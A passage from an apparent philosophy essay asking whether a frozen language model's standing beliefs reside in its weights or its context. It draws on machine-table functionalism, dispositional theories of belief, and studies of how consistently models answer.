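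Cognitive impenetrability is also a circular test for where a language model's beliefs are, because we have to locate its central memory before we can apply the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* defines a system as cognitively impenetrable, to a first approximation, if information in central memory cannot directly influence its operations, with beliefs as the typical example. If a model's central memory is the context, nothing in it can alter the weights. If its central memory is the weights, they influence every operation in the forward pass. The test works for people because we usually know what we have told them and what they have come to believe.

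Pylyshyn allows illness, maturation and long practice to alter the architecture, as long as it does not change in the way that behaviour changes when people find things out. The question for language models is therefore whether training changes the weights in that way. If a developer trains a model on texts that call Lyon the capital until it answers "Lyon", the change in the weights looks rather like finding something out. Pylyshyn also imagines a robot that replaces its own faulty chips. The robot's program starts the process, but explaining the resulting change in its circuits requires saying which chips were where, so the change does not count as cognitive penetration. Training might be an intervention of this kind, since a separate program calculates the adjustment to each weight. Pylyshyn's criterion does not settle which comparison is right, and he grants that what counts as a basic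 operation is relative to a theory.

### What the running system writes to

A programmer might suggest a simpler test, which counts something as part of the state if the running system writes to it and as part of the rule if the system only reads it. The context is state by this test, because the program adds a token to it at every step, and the activations and the KV cache are state because the system writes to them too. This test gives a clearer answer than any of the others, and it puts the weights of a frozen model with the machine table because the system only reads them.

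The test of whether a process writes to the weights needs some repair at the level of hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention that reading a conventional computer's memory essentially means destroying the contents and writing them back, so on such a computer every use of a weight would also write to it. We can avoid the problem by asking whether the process changes the weight's value. Copying θ in the carried description would then not count as a change either.

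A more serious difficulty is where to draw the boundary of the running system. When a server starts up, a program writes the weights into its memory, so if we count startup as part of the run, the system has written to its own weights. If we count the developer's training software as part of the system, it writes to them again with every update. The system prompt would also belong to the rule, because nothing in the conversation changes it once it is in place, even though the same words typed by a user would belong to the state.

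The test detects change over a chosen period, and Chalmers's dial shows why that isn't enough to tell us what we wanted to know. Suppose a person forms a belief in childhood and never revises it. The belief stays the same for most of that person's life, but we would not therefore reclassify it as part of the rule by which the person thinks.

### Is the dispute merely verbal?

So many tests give conditional answers that we may suspect there was nothing to find out. The built-in, carried and loaded descriptions are all true of an ordinary server, and no prompt could distinguish between them. "Rule" and "state" might just be two labels for the same numbers.

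This objection has some merit, and physics has similar cases. A stone dropped near the ground falls ½gt² in t seconds. We can treat g as a constant in the law if we only drop stones on Earth, or as a variable that describes the situation if we also drop them on the Moon. Both treatments are correct. If "table or state" is only a question about how to write down the behaviour of one frozen model, it is no deeper than the question of how to treat g.

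But theories that make the same predictions can still differ in substance. Putnam's example is the claim that light is electromagnetic radiation and the weaker claim that the two always occur together. These claims "open and exclude different questions". The weaker one leaves open what light is, if not the radiation. Similarly, the carried description lets us ask what this machine would do in another weight state, and whether its states at different settings have anything in common. On the built-in description, those are questions about different machines. Psychological laws that hold across many settings of the weights would be a reason to prefer the carried description, and whether such laws exist is a substantive question.

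If mental states are machine-table states, then a different table for a server would mean different mental states. Unless something singles out one description of the server, the theory does not determine which mental states it has. This objection is more damaging to that theory than to the idea that weights might hold beliefs, because whether someone believes that Paris is the capital of France does not seem to depend on how an observer divides the person into rule and state. To decide whether a model's weights hold such a belief, we need an account of what it is to have a belief while not thinking about it, and that account should not presuppose any particular table.

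## Occurrent belief, standing belief and readiness to believe

A woman who is asleep can still believe that Paris is in France. Philosophers call this a standing belief, or a dispositional belief. She is not thinking about Paris, but we would not say that she loses the belief at bedtime and acquires it again each morning. When she wakes up and books a train, she may judge for a moment that Paris is in France, and philosophers call that judgement an occurrent belief.

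The contrast applies to much besides belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first sentence is true only if there are conditions under which she would run a mile that fast. Alston's *Dispositions and Occurrences* (1971) traces the distinction's prominence in the philosophy of mind to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that much of what we call mental consists of dispositions rather than the private inner events that earlier philosophers had supposed.

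The word "dispositional" can mislead here because it suggests that a belief is only a disposition, while "standing" doesn't imply any view of what a belief consists of. Someone can call the sleeper's belief dispositional and also hold that it consists of a record in her memory.

### What makes a belief occurrent

A belief can guide action without being conscious, which counts against the simplest answer, that an occurrent belief is a conscious one. Suppose a cook reaches into the left-hand cupboard for the salt while absorbed in a phone conversation. Her belief that the salt is there need not be conscious, yet it guides her arm, whereas the sleeper's belief about Paris is not guiding any action.

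Another common answer is that an occurrent belief manifests a disposition, as dissolving manifests the solubility of salt. This fits the traveller who books a train, because she already had a standing belief about Paris. But it does not fit someone who looks up and sees that it has just started to rain. Her judgement that it is raining is occurrent, but a moment earlier she had no standing belief that it was raining. The account becomes almost empty if we say that she manifests a different disposition, perhaps a general tendency to believe her eyes, because nearly everything that happens to a person manifests some disposition.

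Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, argues that philosophers usually presuppose one of these two answers and that neither is adequate. Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states, whose own neural properties fluctuate noticeably, so that each is a process and not just a lasting condition. On this account, the cook's belief is occurrent if the neurons that underlie it are active in the right way, whether or not she is aware of it. But neurons might be active for other reasons. The sleeper's brain might refresh old memories at night, so that the cells holding the information about Paris fire for a while without affecting her dreams or anything else. The state would then have plenty of internal activity even though she was not using the belief.

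A later reply to Bartlett defines occurrent states by their external activity instead. A state is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, that is, causally interacting with other mental states or with lower-level processes of input and output. Refreshing a memory in isolation would not count. The definition suits functionalism because it describes an occurrent state as one currently playing its causal role, without mentioning neurons. However, it may count too many states as occurrent. A man locks his front door and spends a relaxed evening without thinking about it again. If he lost the belief that the door was locked, he would start to worry, so the belief is arguably keeping him calm all evening, but it would be odd to call it occurrent the whole time. A defender could deny that keeping worry away is a causal interaction, but would then have to say which influences do count.

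These accounts differ on the cook and the man with the locked door, but under all of them an ordinary sleeper's belief about Paris is a standing belief. The remaining question is what she has while the belief is inactive.

### A record in memory

On the most common view, a person with a standing belief has a representation of its content in memory. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about it for several days. Kai remembers the fact while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter, and mentions it. The standing belief became occurrent when Kai retrieved the representation from memory. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe retrieval as activating the content, for example by bringing it into working memory. They add that some standing beliefs are easier to access than others, and that different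 prompts may bring them back.

Storing a representation is not enough for believing it. An actor who has learned the part of Hamlet remembers hundreds of sentences, including some about being a prince of Denmark, but believes few of them. Philosophers who favour this view therefore also require the representation to be available as a premise in reasoning and as a guide when the person is deciding how to get what she wants. They sometimes say that such a representation is in the person's "belief box", which is a metaphor for this role and not a place in the brain.

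They also disagree about what the representations are like. If they resemble sentences, a hiker who changes "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" changes only that belief, and must separately work out the new distance from the peak to the coast. If they resemble a map, moving the peak changes all these distances at once. The map view easily explains how one new belief can effortlessly alter many others, but it is harder to reconcile with people who hold inconsistent beliefs, since a single map cannot put the peak in two places. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a similar disagreement about how memory is organized. On one model, all of a person's beliefs belong to a single web, in which any change can affect the whole. On another, beliefs are stored in separate fragments, so a person can update one and leave a logically related one unchanged. Different fragments might even contain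 copies of the same belief.

The stored-representation view also has trouble accounting for how many beliefs people seem to have. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but nobody stores a separate representation of each. The usual solution is to say that the person explicitly believes that there are eight and implicitly, or tacitly, believes whatever she could quickly derive from that. But speed is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between what she implicitly believes and what she could merely work out.

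### A pattern of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000) holds that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people ordinarily associate with the belief. He denies that having a belief depends on having a particular kind of record. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. It also includes phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty, and cognitive ones, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house.

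In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel takes up Ryle's point that beliefs are "multi-track" dispositions, which show themselves in many kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will, among many other things, readily say so and agree with others who say so. No single one of these behaviours is necessary or sufficient for having the belief.

People can also believe something and fail to do what the belief disposes them to do. Joe may keep quiet about the beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel regards such failures as excused, along with those caused by a general shutdown of the mind. The woman asleep in bed would not answer a question about Paris, but this doesn't count against her belief, just as blacking out wouldn't count against Joe's. But if Joe tells a guest that he has no beer, and he is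 neither lying nor confused about the question, it is natural to conclude that he does not believe there is any. No complete set of rules exists for telling the two kinds of failure apart, and Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could write one.

This view has the advantage of allowing for partial belief. Someone who has learned a fact imperfectly, or is deceiving himself, may have only half of the relevant dispositions. Schwitzgebel compares such cases to personality traits. A person can be extraverted in some ways and not others, and there need be no further fact about whether he is really an extravert. A representation, on the other hand, seems to be either in memory or not. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, and regard it as an older dispositional theory with a few adjustments.

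One older objection to such theories is that the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas help. A theorist who tries to define belief purely in terms of outward behaviour cannot mention those other mental states without circularity. Schwitzgebel can mention them because he does not try to define belief that way. As a result, his account does not explain how a purely physical system could have beliefs at all.

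Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, uses a case to separate the two views. Suppose a future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's belief box that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But Andi says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, assumes that a man-sized giraffe in a picture is not a newborn, and is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. Nobody is threatening her, and she has no strange ideas about numbers. It is very hard to accept that Andi believes giraffes are born six feet tall.

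A defender of stored representations can reply that a sentence with so little influence on Andi's thinking does not play the role of a belief and so was never in the box. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Schwitzgebel by making that role essential. The remaining dispute is whether a person who fits the whole pattern must also have an internal representation of the fact. A chess player might always bring her queen out early because of many specific habits, without any representation that means "get the queen out early". If we say she believes in doing so, we no longer treat a representation as necessary for belief.

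### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person already has but is not currently thinking about, from dispositions to believe, which are readinesses to form beliefs she does not yet have. Someone who learned at school that 7 times 8 is 56 has a dispositional belief that it is. She has probably never considered what 4,012 plus 5 is, though she would almost certainly say 4,017 at once if asked. With Audi's distinction, we can say that until she is asked, she has only a disposition to believe that the answer is 4,017.

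The two answers may look alike, since she gives both promptly and confidently, but she retrieves 56 from memory and has to work out 4,017, however little effort that takes. She might also forget that 7 times 8 is 56 and still be able to add, while an injury that left her unable to add would remove her readiness to give 4,017 and countless other sums.

Some dispositions to believe are clearly not beliefs. A woman sits with her eyes closed in a blue-walled room she has never seen. If she opened her eyes, she would immediately believe the walls were blue. But she doesn't believe it now, and if asked their colour, she would say she didn't know. A gullible man is similarly disposed to believe almost anything a salesman tells him tomorrow, including things that contradict one another.

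Sums are a less clear case than the colour of the wall, because the answer doesn't depend on new information from outside. Mandelbaum and Ballarini discuss the thought that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Most people have never considered it but would agree at once, and one might say they tacitly believed it all along. On the stored-representation view, the choice between "tacit belief" and "disposition to believe" seems mostly a matter of wording, because everyone can agree that the content was not in memory and was easy to derive.

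The sum is a harder case for Schwitzgebel, because even before anyone asks, the person is disposed to say 4,017, to be surprised if a calculator displays 4,018, and to rely on the correct total when counting money. She fits much of the stereotype for believing that 4,012 plus 5 is 4,017. A dispositionalist who denies that she believes it would have to discount dispositions that operate only by causing her to form a new belief. That restriction is reasonable, but it refers to what goes on inside her, which Schwitzgebel wanted to leave out of the definition.

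### The glass and its fragility

A disposition usually has an underlying basis. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, even if it never breaks. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982) that every disposition has such a basis, that the disposition is distinct from its basis, and that the disposition itself causes nothing.

They define the basis as the property or combination of properties that, together with the trigger, is causally sufficient for the result. For fragility, the trigger is a knock and the result is breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, their argument that there must be a basis starts from a deterministic world. When someone knocks an object, it is already determined whether the object will break. If it is determined not to break, the object is not fragile, and if it is determined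 to break, some earlier condition is sufficient to cause the breaking. That condition includes the basis.

One argument that dispositions are distinct from their bases is that the same disposition can have different bases. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical to each of these bases, the bases would be identical to each other, which they are not. Putnam's argument about pain in mammals and octopuses has the same form.

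A second argument assumes that the word "fragility" refers to the same property in every possible situation, and that the name of a certain molecular structure does too. If both refer to one property, they must do so in every possible situation. But a different structure could have made things fragile, so fragility and the structure are two properties. Prior and Jackson conclude that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some other property that makes a thing break when struck. That other property then seems to be the whole cause of the glass breaking, with fragility contributing nothing.

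Other philosophers resist the conclusion. David Armstrong holds that fragility is whatever property makes things break, and that in the actual world this property is a certain structure. Stephen Mumford accepts that fragility in general is not any one structure, but argues that each glass's fragility is identical to its having the structure it has. Prior had anticipated this argument years earlier, and objected that it is hard to understand how one instance could belong to two properties.

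The dispute affects what a neuroscientist could discover about belief. Suppose a pattern of connections in the sleeper's brain explains why she would answer "France" if someone woke her and asked where Paris is. On the stored-representation view, the pattern may be the belief itself, if it represents Paris as being in France and plays the right role. If the belief is a disposition, and Prior and her co-authors are right, the pattern is only the basis of the belief. Another person could have the same belief on a different basis. A single basis can also support several dispositions, as the free electrons in copper make it conduct both heat and electricity, so one pattern of connections could be the basis of several beliefs.

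The claim that dispositions cause nothing poses a difficulty for a dispositional theory of belief, since we ordinarily suppose that Kai mentioned the snails because of what Kai believed. A dispositionalist can say that the disposition's basis caused the remark, and that the belief explains it in the way that fragility explains why a glass broke. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly we take the ordinary idea that beliefs cause actions. The difficulty does not arise on Armstrong's or Mumford's view, because the disposition and its basis are not competing causes.

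### Knowing that and knowing how

A sleeping cyclist still knows how to ride a bicycle. Like a standing belief, this knowledge persists while inactive and affects what she does in the right circumstances, but it is not obviously a belief. Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, such as that Seoul is the capital of Korea. Philosophers have traditionally treated knowing that as a kind of belief, one that is at least true and justified. But if knowing how to ride were also a kind of belief, the cyclist would need a huge number of beliefs about small adjustments of balance that she could never put into words. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson dispute Ryle's distinction, arguing that knowing how is a form of knowing that.

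Skills and dispositions to believe often work together. The woman who answers 4,017 is disposed to believe that answer partly because she knows how to add. Unlike this skill, the belief it produces is true or false.

Experiments on memory show another way that something can persist without being an ordinary belief. A psychologist asks people to memorize pairs of words, such as "bird" and "truck", and brings them back two weeks later. For most pairs, the participants can no longer supply the second word when they see the first. But if they learn the forgotten pairs more easily the second time, the first session must have left something behind. Psychologists call this implicit memory. A representation of the pair may well have survived in the brain, but a participant who can neither say what went with "bird" nor use the information in reasoning hardly believes that it was "truck".

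### Tests for a standing belief

The two theories of standing belief lead to different versions of each test:

| Test | If belief is a stored representation | If belief is a pattern of dispositions | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it persist while inactive? | The representation stays in memory when the person is not using it. | The person would still respond in the relevant ways if she were awake and had occasion to. | A passing thought that leaves no trace |
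| Can it be true or false? | The representation has a definite content. | The dispositions fit the stereotype for believing a particular proposition. | Knowing how to ride a bicycle, on Ryle's view |
| Does it play the role of a belief? | The person can use the content in reasoning and in deciding what to do. | Her speech, actions, inferences and feelings mostly fit, apart from excused failures. | The actor's lines |
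| Did she have it before the question came up? | The content was already in memory or, if implicit beliefs count, followed swiftly from what was. | Enough of the pattern was already in place. | The colour of the unseen wall |

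## Can a machine-state theory allow for standing beliefs

If each psychological state is a machine-table state, a person has a given belief if and only if she is in the matching state of her table. But a person who believes that Paris is in France keeps that belief while she sleeps, even though her total state changes all night as she dreams and turns over. Block and Fodor concluded that the theory cannot plausibly distinguish dispositional states, such as beliefs and desires, from occurrent ones, such as sensations and thoughts.

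### The state a machine is in and the states it could be in

Block describes a vending machine that sells Coke for a dime (ten cents) and also accepts nickels (five cents). In S₁, the full price is due. A nickel moves the machine to S₂ and produces no output. In S₂, a second nickel produces a Coke, while a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change. Either coin returns the machine to S₁. As a crude illustration of the theory, we could call S₁ a desire for a dime and S₂ a desire for a nickel, though no functionalist thinks that a vending machine desires anything.

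The obvious way to add dispositional states is to use the rest of the machine's table. The machine's occurrent state is then the state it is currently in, and its dispositional states are the states in its table. In S₁, the machine would have an occurrent desire for a dime and a dispositional desire for a nickel.

Block and Fodor reject this proposal because it implies that every dispositional state is also a possible occurrent state, since a machine can be in any of its table's states at one time or another. Many dispositions can be occurrent. Someone who speaks French may be speaking French at some moment, and a greedy person may be being greedy. But nobody "is believing that P" or "is desiring a lollipop". If such states are never occurrent, no machine-table state can correspond to them.

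The grammatical evidence is fairly weak, because a traveller's momentary judgement that Paris is in France could be the belief's occurrent counterpart even though English has no progressive form of "believe". The proposal still fails because a table contains too many states, so every readiness to form a belief would count as a belief. A language model's table includes contexts in which somebody has reported that France moved its capital to Lyon, and in some of them the model will answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital. If it were enough for the table to contain such a state, the model would already believe that the capital is Lyon before reading any such report, and would also believe that it is Paris.

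Block and Fodor consider two ways out. The first is to accept that there is an occurrent, perhaps nonconscious, state of believing that P. They grant that psychologists might some day have theoretical grounds for this, but they saw none in 1972 and thought we should not accept such a state just because a theory requires it. The proposal looks better than they allowed, since the cook who reaches for the salt is arguably in just such a state, but it does not account for the sleeper's beliefs.

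The other way out is to say that a belief corresponds to some abstract property of the whole machine table. In their deliberately far-fetched example, an organism believes that the sun is 93,000,000 miles away if and only if the first n columns of its table contain only odd integers. They accept that something like this may be true, but anyone who adopts it has to give up the claim that each psychological state is a machine-table state.

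### One state at a time

Block and Fodor object that what a person does may depend on what she is feeling and thinking at the same moment. An automaton is in only one machine-table state at a time, so it can represent psychological states that follow one another but not states that occur together. The vending machine, for example, cannot be in the state of needing a dime and the state of needing a nickel at once. The objection is stronger for standing beliefs, because a person has thousands of them at any moment.

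They suggest modelling an organism as several automata that run in parallel and communicate. Each psychological state could then be a machine-table state of one automaton in the group. Suppose that a person's beliefs consist of answers to 30 independent yes-or-no questions, with a two-state automaton for each. The group has 60 states in total. A single automaton that represents the same beliefs needs a state for every combination of answers, or 2³⁰ states (about 1.07 billion). If one of the questions is whether Paris is in France, a person who believes that it is could be in any of half of those states, so no single state is that belief.

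### A belief as a set of total states

We could therefore identify the belief with that half. A person believes that Paris is in France if her total state belongs to a certain set. A total state can belong to many sets, so she can have many beliefs at once. She keeps a belief as long as her total state stays in its set, even as that state changes. Block and Fodor mention in a footnote the similar possibility that each machine-table state corresponds to a conjunction of psychological states.

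For a language model, the table lets us define such a set exactly. If q is the prompt "The capital of France is", the set might be

B = {c : p_θ(Paris | c ⊕ q) > 0.9},

that is, all contexts c in which the model would very probably continue with "Paris" if the user added q. A conversation about soup belongs to B although nobody in it has mentioned France. A context that contains the news about Lyon may not. The contexts in which the model is actually using the fact would form a smaller set inside B, so the occurrent belief need not be a separate state. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, defends a comparable view of emotions, on which an active emotional state is a dispositional one in the course of manifesting itself.

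Membership of B is what Block and Fodor call a computational state, any state we can characterize in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and machine-table states. Another of their examples is having just run through a computation involving 372 machine-table states. They leave open that psychological states correspond to computational states, so they could accept this repair.

However, there are very many computational states. The toy model with four contexts has 16 sets of contexts, and a model with N contexts has 2^N. The table does not mark any of these sets as beliefs. We chose the prompt q and the threshold of 0.9 because we already had an idea of what it is to believe that Paris is the capital. A set defined in the same way for "4,012 plus 5 is" would not distinguish a model that stores the answer from one that works it out each time. The repair allows for standing beliefs, but we need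 a separate theory of belief to identify them.

### A belief as part of a structured state

Another possibility is that a machine's total state has parts and that a belief is one of them. Suppose a user mentions that her sister is called Ingrid and then asks for help with a soup recipe. The sentence about Ingrid remains in the context while the model writes about soup. At every step, attention still determines how much those tokens contribute, but their contribution may be close to zero. If the model has a belief about the sister, that belief is a part of its current state that has almost no effect at the moment. The vending-machine proposal treated a machine's whole current state as occurrent, but we don't have to if states have parts.

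The model also gains and loses the belief about Ingrid in the right way. It gains the belief by a transition in its table when the user types the sentence. If the conversation goes on long enough, the sentence drops out of the context window, and the model can no longer answer a question about the sister's name. The model therefore has the belief in some total states but not in others.

Structured states help with another objection from Block and Fodor. Apart from limits of memory and lifespan, a person can believe infinitely many things, such as that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on, but a machine table lists only finitely many states. The table also leaves out how beliefs are related, since believing P is somehow a constituent of believing P and Q, and machine-table states have no constituents. Sentences have constituents, and there is no limit to how many we can form, because we build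 them from a fixed vocabulary by applying rules repeatedly. The same is true of contexts, up to the length of the window.

A model's context can contain a sentence that the model does not believe. "Ingrid is a nurse and Olav is a baker" and "Ingrid is a nurse or Olav is a baker" both contain "Olav is a baker", but someone who accepts only the second sentence need not believe that Olav is a baker. Block and Fodor point out this difference between "and" and "or" and leave it for a theory of belief to explain. Whether part of a context functions as a belief depends on what the model then does with it, which the weights determine.

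This repair also doesn't tell us where the model's belief about Paris is, because nobody has put that belief in the context. On the carried description, which counts the weights θ as part of the state, the belief could be in θ. But no transition changes θ, so the belief would distinguish the model's state only from states the model can never reach.

### A belief as a feature of the table

The remaining option is the abstract property of the whole table. Suppose a frozen model believes that Paris is the capital of France if its table gives "Paris" a probability above 0.9 after the bare prompt q. The table has that row whatever context the model is in, so the model has the belief while it is discussing soup and while it is idle between conversations, as it should if the belief is a standing one.

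On this view, however, the belief cannot be a machine state. Like the weights, it is present in every total state, so it does not distinguish one from another.

Evidence cannot change such a belief either. Even if a model is given the news of the move to Lyon and uses it in every answer, the row for the bare prompt is unchanged, so by our definition the model still believes that the capital is Paris. If a person read the same news and used it in the same way, we would say she had changed her mind.

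The model can lose the belief only if somebody changes its weights, because no input can change its machine table. The server then realizes a different automaton. On the machine-state theory this is a drastic change, as another argument in Block and Fodor shows. Two machine-table states are of the same type only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states with the same probabilities. So if you would most probably say "damn" on stubbing your toe and I would say "darn", your pain and mine are different types of state. The states that lead to them also differ in type, because they have different next states.

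In the toy model, raising the weight of 2 to 3 changes only the rows for aa and ba. But ab and bb can both lead to ba, which is now a different state, so they are different states too, and none of the original four remains.

If beliefs are features of the table, and so not machine states, they can still survive when every machine state is replaced. Two tables can share a feature without sharing any state. For example, with either weight, the toy model is more likely to produce an a when the last token is a than when it is b, whatever the earlier tokens were. Similarly, a change of weights might remove a model's belief about Paris and leave its belief about Oslo alone.

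This repair also treats models and people differently, which should bother a functionalist. On Putnam's account, a person who learns or forgets a capital can move to another state in the same table. The frozen model's belief about Paris is a feature of the table itself, because the training that produced it was not part of the automaton's run, so the model cannot gain or lose the belief while it operates. If a mental state's role determines what kind of state it is, it is unclear whether the person's belief and the model's are the same kind.

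### Occurrent states as processes

Functionalism may have as much difficulty with occurrent states as with standing ones. In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, Bartlett (2017) starts from U. T. Place's 1956 proposal that consciousness is a brain process and argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the word "process". According to a well-known argument, conscious experiences cannot be functional states because experiences are occurrent and functional states are dispositional. Bartlett thinks this argument fails as it stands. One reason to doubt it, offered by Alston, is that a dispositional analysis of a concept does not settle what the state itself is like.

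Bartlett repairs the argument by adding that occurrent states are processes. Experiences are occurrent, so they are processes. A functional state, as philosophers usually conceive it, cannot be a process, so experiences are not functional states of the usual kind.

Block's parity machine helps explain why a functional state might not be a process. Its state S₁ could be the position of a gear that sits still until the next 1 arrives. The position counts as S₁ because of what would happen then, so nothing has to happen in the meantime. If pain were like S₁, it could in principle consist of something just as still. A functionalist could insist that only an active state can play the role of pain, but that would restrict what can fill the role, and the restriction isn't part of the abstract role itself. Bartlett thinks functionalists can meet this challenge only if they stop defining functional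 states by purely abstract causal roles.

Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, examines the same weakness using a case from Michael Antony. Sam is in pain, and a signal is halfway from the active pain region of his brain to a region that plans actions. At that moment, an imaginary technology disables the planning region. Activity in the pain region can no longer lead to a plan for finding aspirin, so it has lost part of the role that is supposed to make it pain. If we disable enough such regions, functionalism implies that Sam's pain stops, even though we have disabled only idle parts of his brain.

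Antony relies on the intuition that idle parts cannot matter to a present experience. Bartlett shares it but admits that functionalists have a principled reply, since they count the planning region's readiness as part of what realizes the pain. He therefore argues from a different principle: when someone is attending to an experience, a change in it immediately changes how they are disposed to think, feel or act. Disabling an idle region could not affect Sam's immediate thoughts or behaviour, so it could not have ended his pain.

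A similar case, which doesn't require supposing that the model feels anything, arises in a mixture-of-experts model, which skips most of its weights for any one token. If an engineer deletes a block of weights that no layer selects for the current token, the activations and the next-token distribution stay the same. But the machine table has changed for other contexts, so by the strict criterion the model's present machine-table state is of a new type. This is an odd thing to say about an occurrent state, but much less odd about a standing belief, which could easily vanish without affecting what the system is doing now.

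### Functionalism without total states

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary functionalists have given up machine-table states because these are total states of a system. They instead use a method that David Lewis introduced in 1972, building on work by Frank Ramsey. The method replaces each mental term in a psychological theory with a variable. Block illustrates it with a tiny theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To be in pain is then to be in a state that skin damage causes and that causes both a cry of "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow.

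Defining states together does not by itself solve the problem of simultaneous states, because the definition of S₁ in the parity machine also introduces two states together, and that machine can only be in one of them at a time. The little theory allows a person to be in pain and worried at once because pain and worry are partial states.

With partial states, we can also write the difference between standing and occurrent belief into the theory. A very simplified version might be:

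x believes that P if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that
(1) learning that P causes F₁,
(2) F₁ persists when nothing is drawing on it,
(3) F₁ and a question about P together cause F₂,
(4) F₂ causes an answer that agrees with P, and
(5) x is in F₁.

Here F₁ is the standing belief and F₂ is the occurrent judgement. A serious version would have to mention desires, since people do not always answer questions truthfully. The definition does not require F₁ to be a total state or to change while the system is running.

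Maley and Piccinini, in *Get the Latest Upgrade*, describe the history of functionalism as a series of software versions. They note that cognitive scientists never used Turing machine tables in their theories, and that the next version replaced the tables with computational theories of psychology. Later versions explain a mind by analysing it into components, one of which could be a memory. Philosophers who believe in a language of thought add that mental representations are structured like sentences. This answers the objections about structure and about the unlimited number of possible beliefs, and a person can store many such representations at once.

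None of this automatically answers Bartlett, because a role in a psychological theory can be just as abstract as a role in a machine table. Mechanistic functionalism seems better able to do so. As Maley and Piccinini describe it, this view explains the mind by its components, their activities and their organization, so it could require that an occurrent state involve some activity but that a standing state only be in place.

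Connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network, have the opposite problem from the machine-state theorist. In Maley and Piccinini's summary, connectionists take mental representations to be patterns of activation, which the network's connection strengths establish. These patterns suit occurrent thoughts, but they disappear when the network is idle. A connectionist who thinks an idle network still has beliefs must either locate them in the connection strengths or treat them as dispositions to produce the patterns again.

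## The view that weights hold standing beliefs

Chalmers locates a language model's dispositional attitudes in its weights, which are the strengths of its connections, and its active attitudes in its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make the same distinction in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They place a model's dispositional representations in its weights and identify its occurrent ones with the activations that a prompt produces.

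The two proposals differ in that Chalmers is talking about attitudes such as belief, while Goldstein and Levinstein are talking about representations. An actor can have a representation of Hamlet's lines in memory without believing them. In the same footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a frozen model's dispositional representations may not be beliefs. Someone can therefore accept the mapping and still deny that weights hold beliefs.

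Neither paper gives a full argument that they do, but we can construct one:

1. A frozen model gives the right answer about the capital of France, and relies on it, in many contexts that do not supply it.
2. Something that persists from one context to the next explains this.
3. In a frozen model, only the weights persist.
4. If something persists in a system and explains why the system keeps getting a fact right, then it holds a standing belief in that fact.
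5. Therefore, the weights hold a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to objection, and the fourth is open to several.

### How steady the answers are

Completing one sentence correctly would show very little, so the first premise has to cover many kinds of use. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for a version of belief that does not require conscious experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked directly, often relies on the fact when it is relevant to something else, and rarely denies it or professes ignorance. It should also commonly draw the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing. These dispositions should be fairly stable unless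 the model receives evidence against the claim.

Schwitzgebel thought the language models of early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first gave him iron as the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. But he made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, on which he found the models very stable. That exception is enough for the argument, which concerns a single fact.

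More recent models do better on harder questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to differently worded questions were consistent. In one of three settings, the model reads a patient's details and has to assess whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. It answers sixteen prompts about each patient, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to order a test if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder used the answers to some prompts to infer the model's degree of belief about that patient, a single number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

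This is good evidence that capable models have something like coherent beliefs, but those beliefs are about a patient the model has only just read about, so they cannot have been in the weights beforehand. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change considerably while it reasons. The weights are involved less directly. Much of the medical knowledge that the model applies to the patient is not in the prompt, so it must come from the weights.

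The argument depends more on whether a model's answers are consistent than on whether they are correct. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, and no stable belief on the matter if its answer depends on the wording of the prompt.

### Remembering, working out and knowing how

Consistent answers do not by themselves show that a model held a belief before it was asked. A person asked to add 4,012 and 5 also answers consistently, but only her ability to add persists between answers. Agarwal's transplants of activations indicated that a language model likewise forms its answer after the question arrives. Its weights may therefore give it only what Audi calls a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form the belief.

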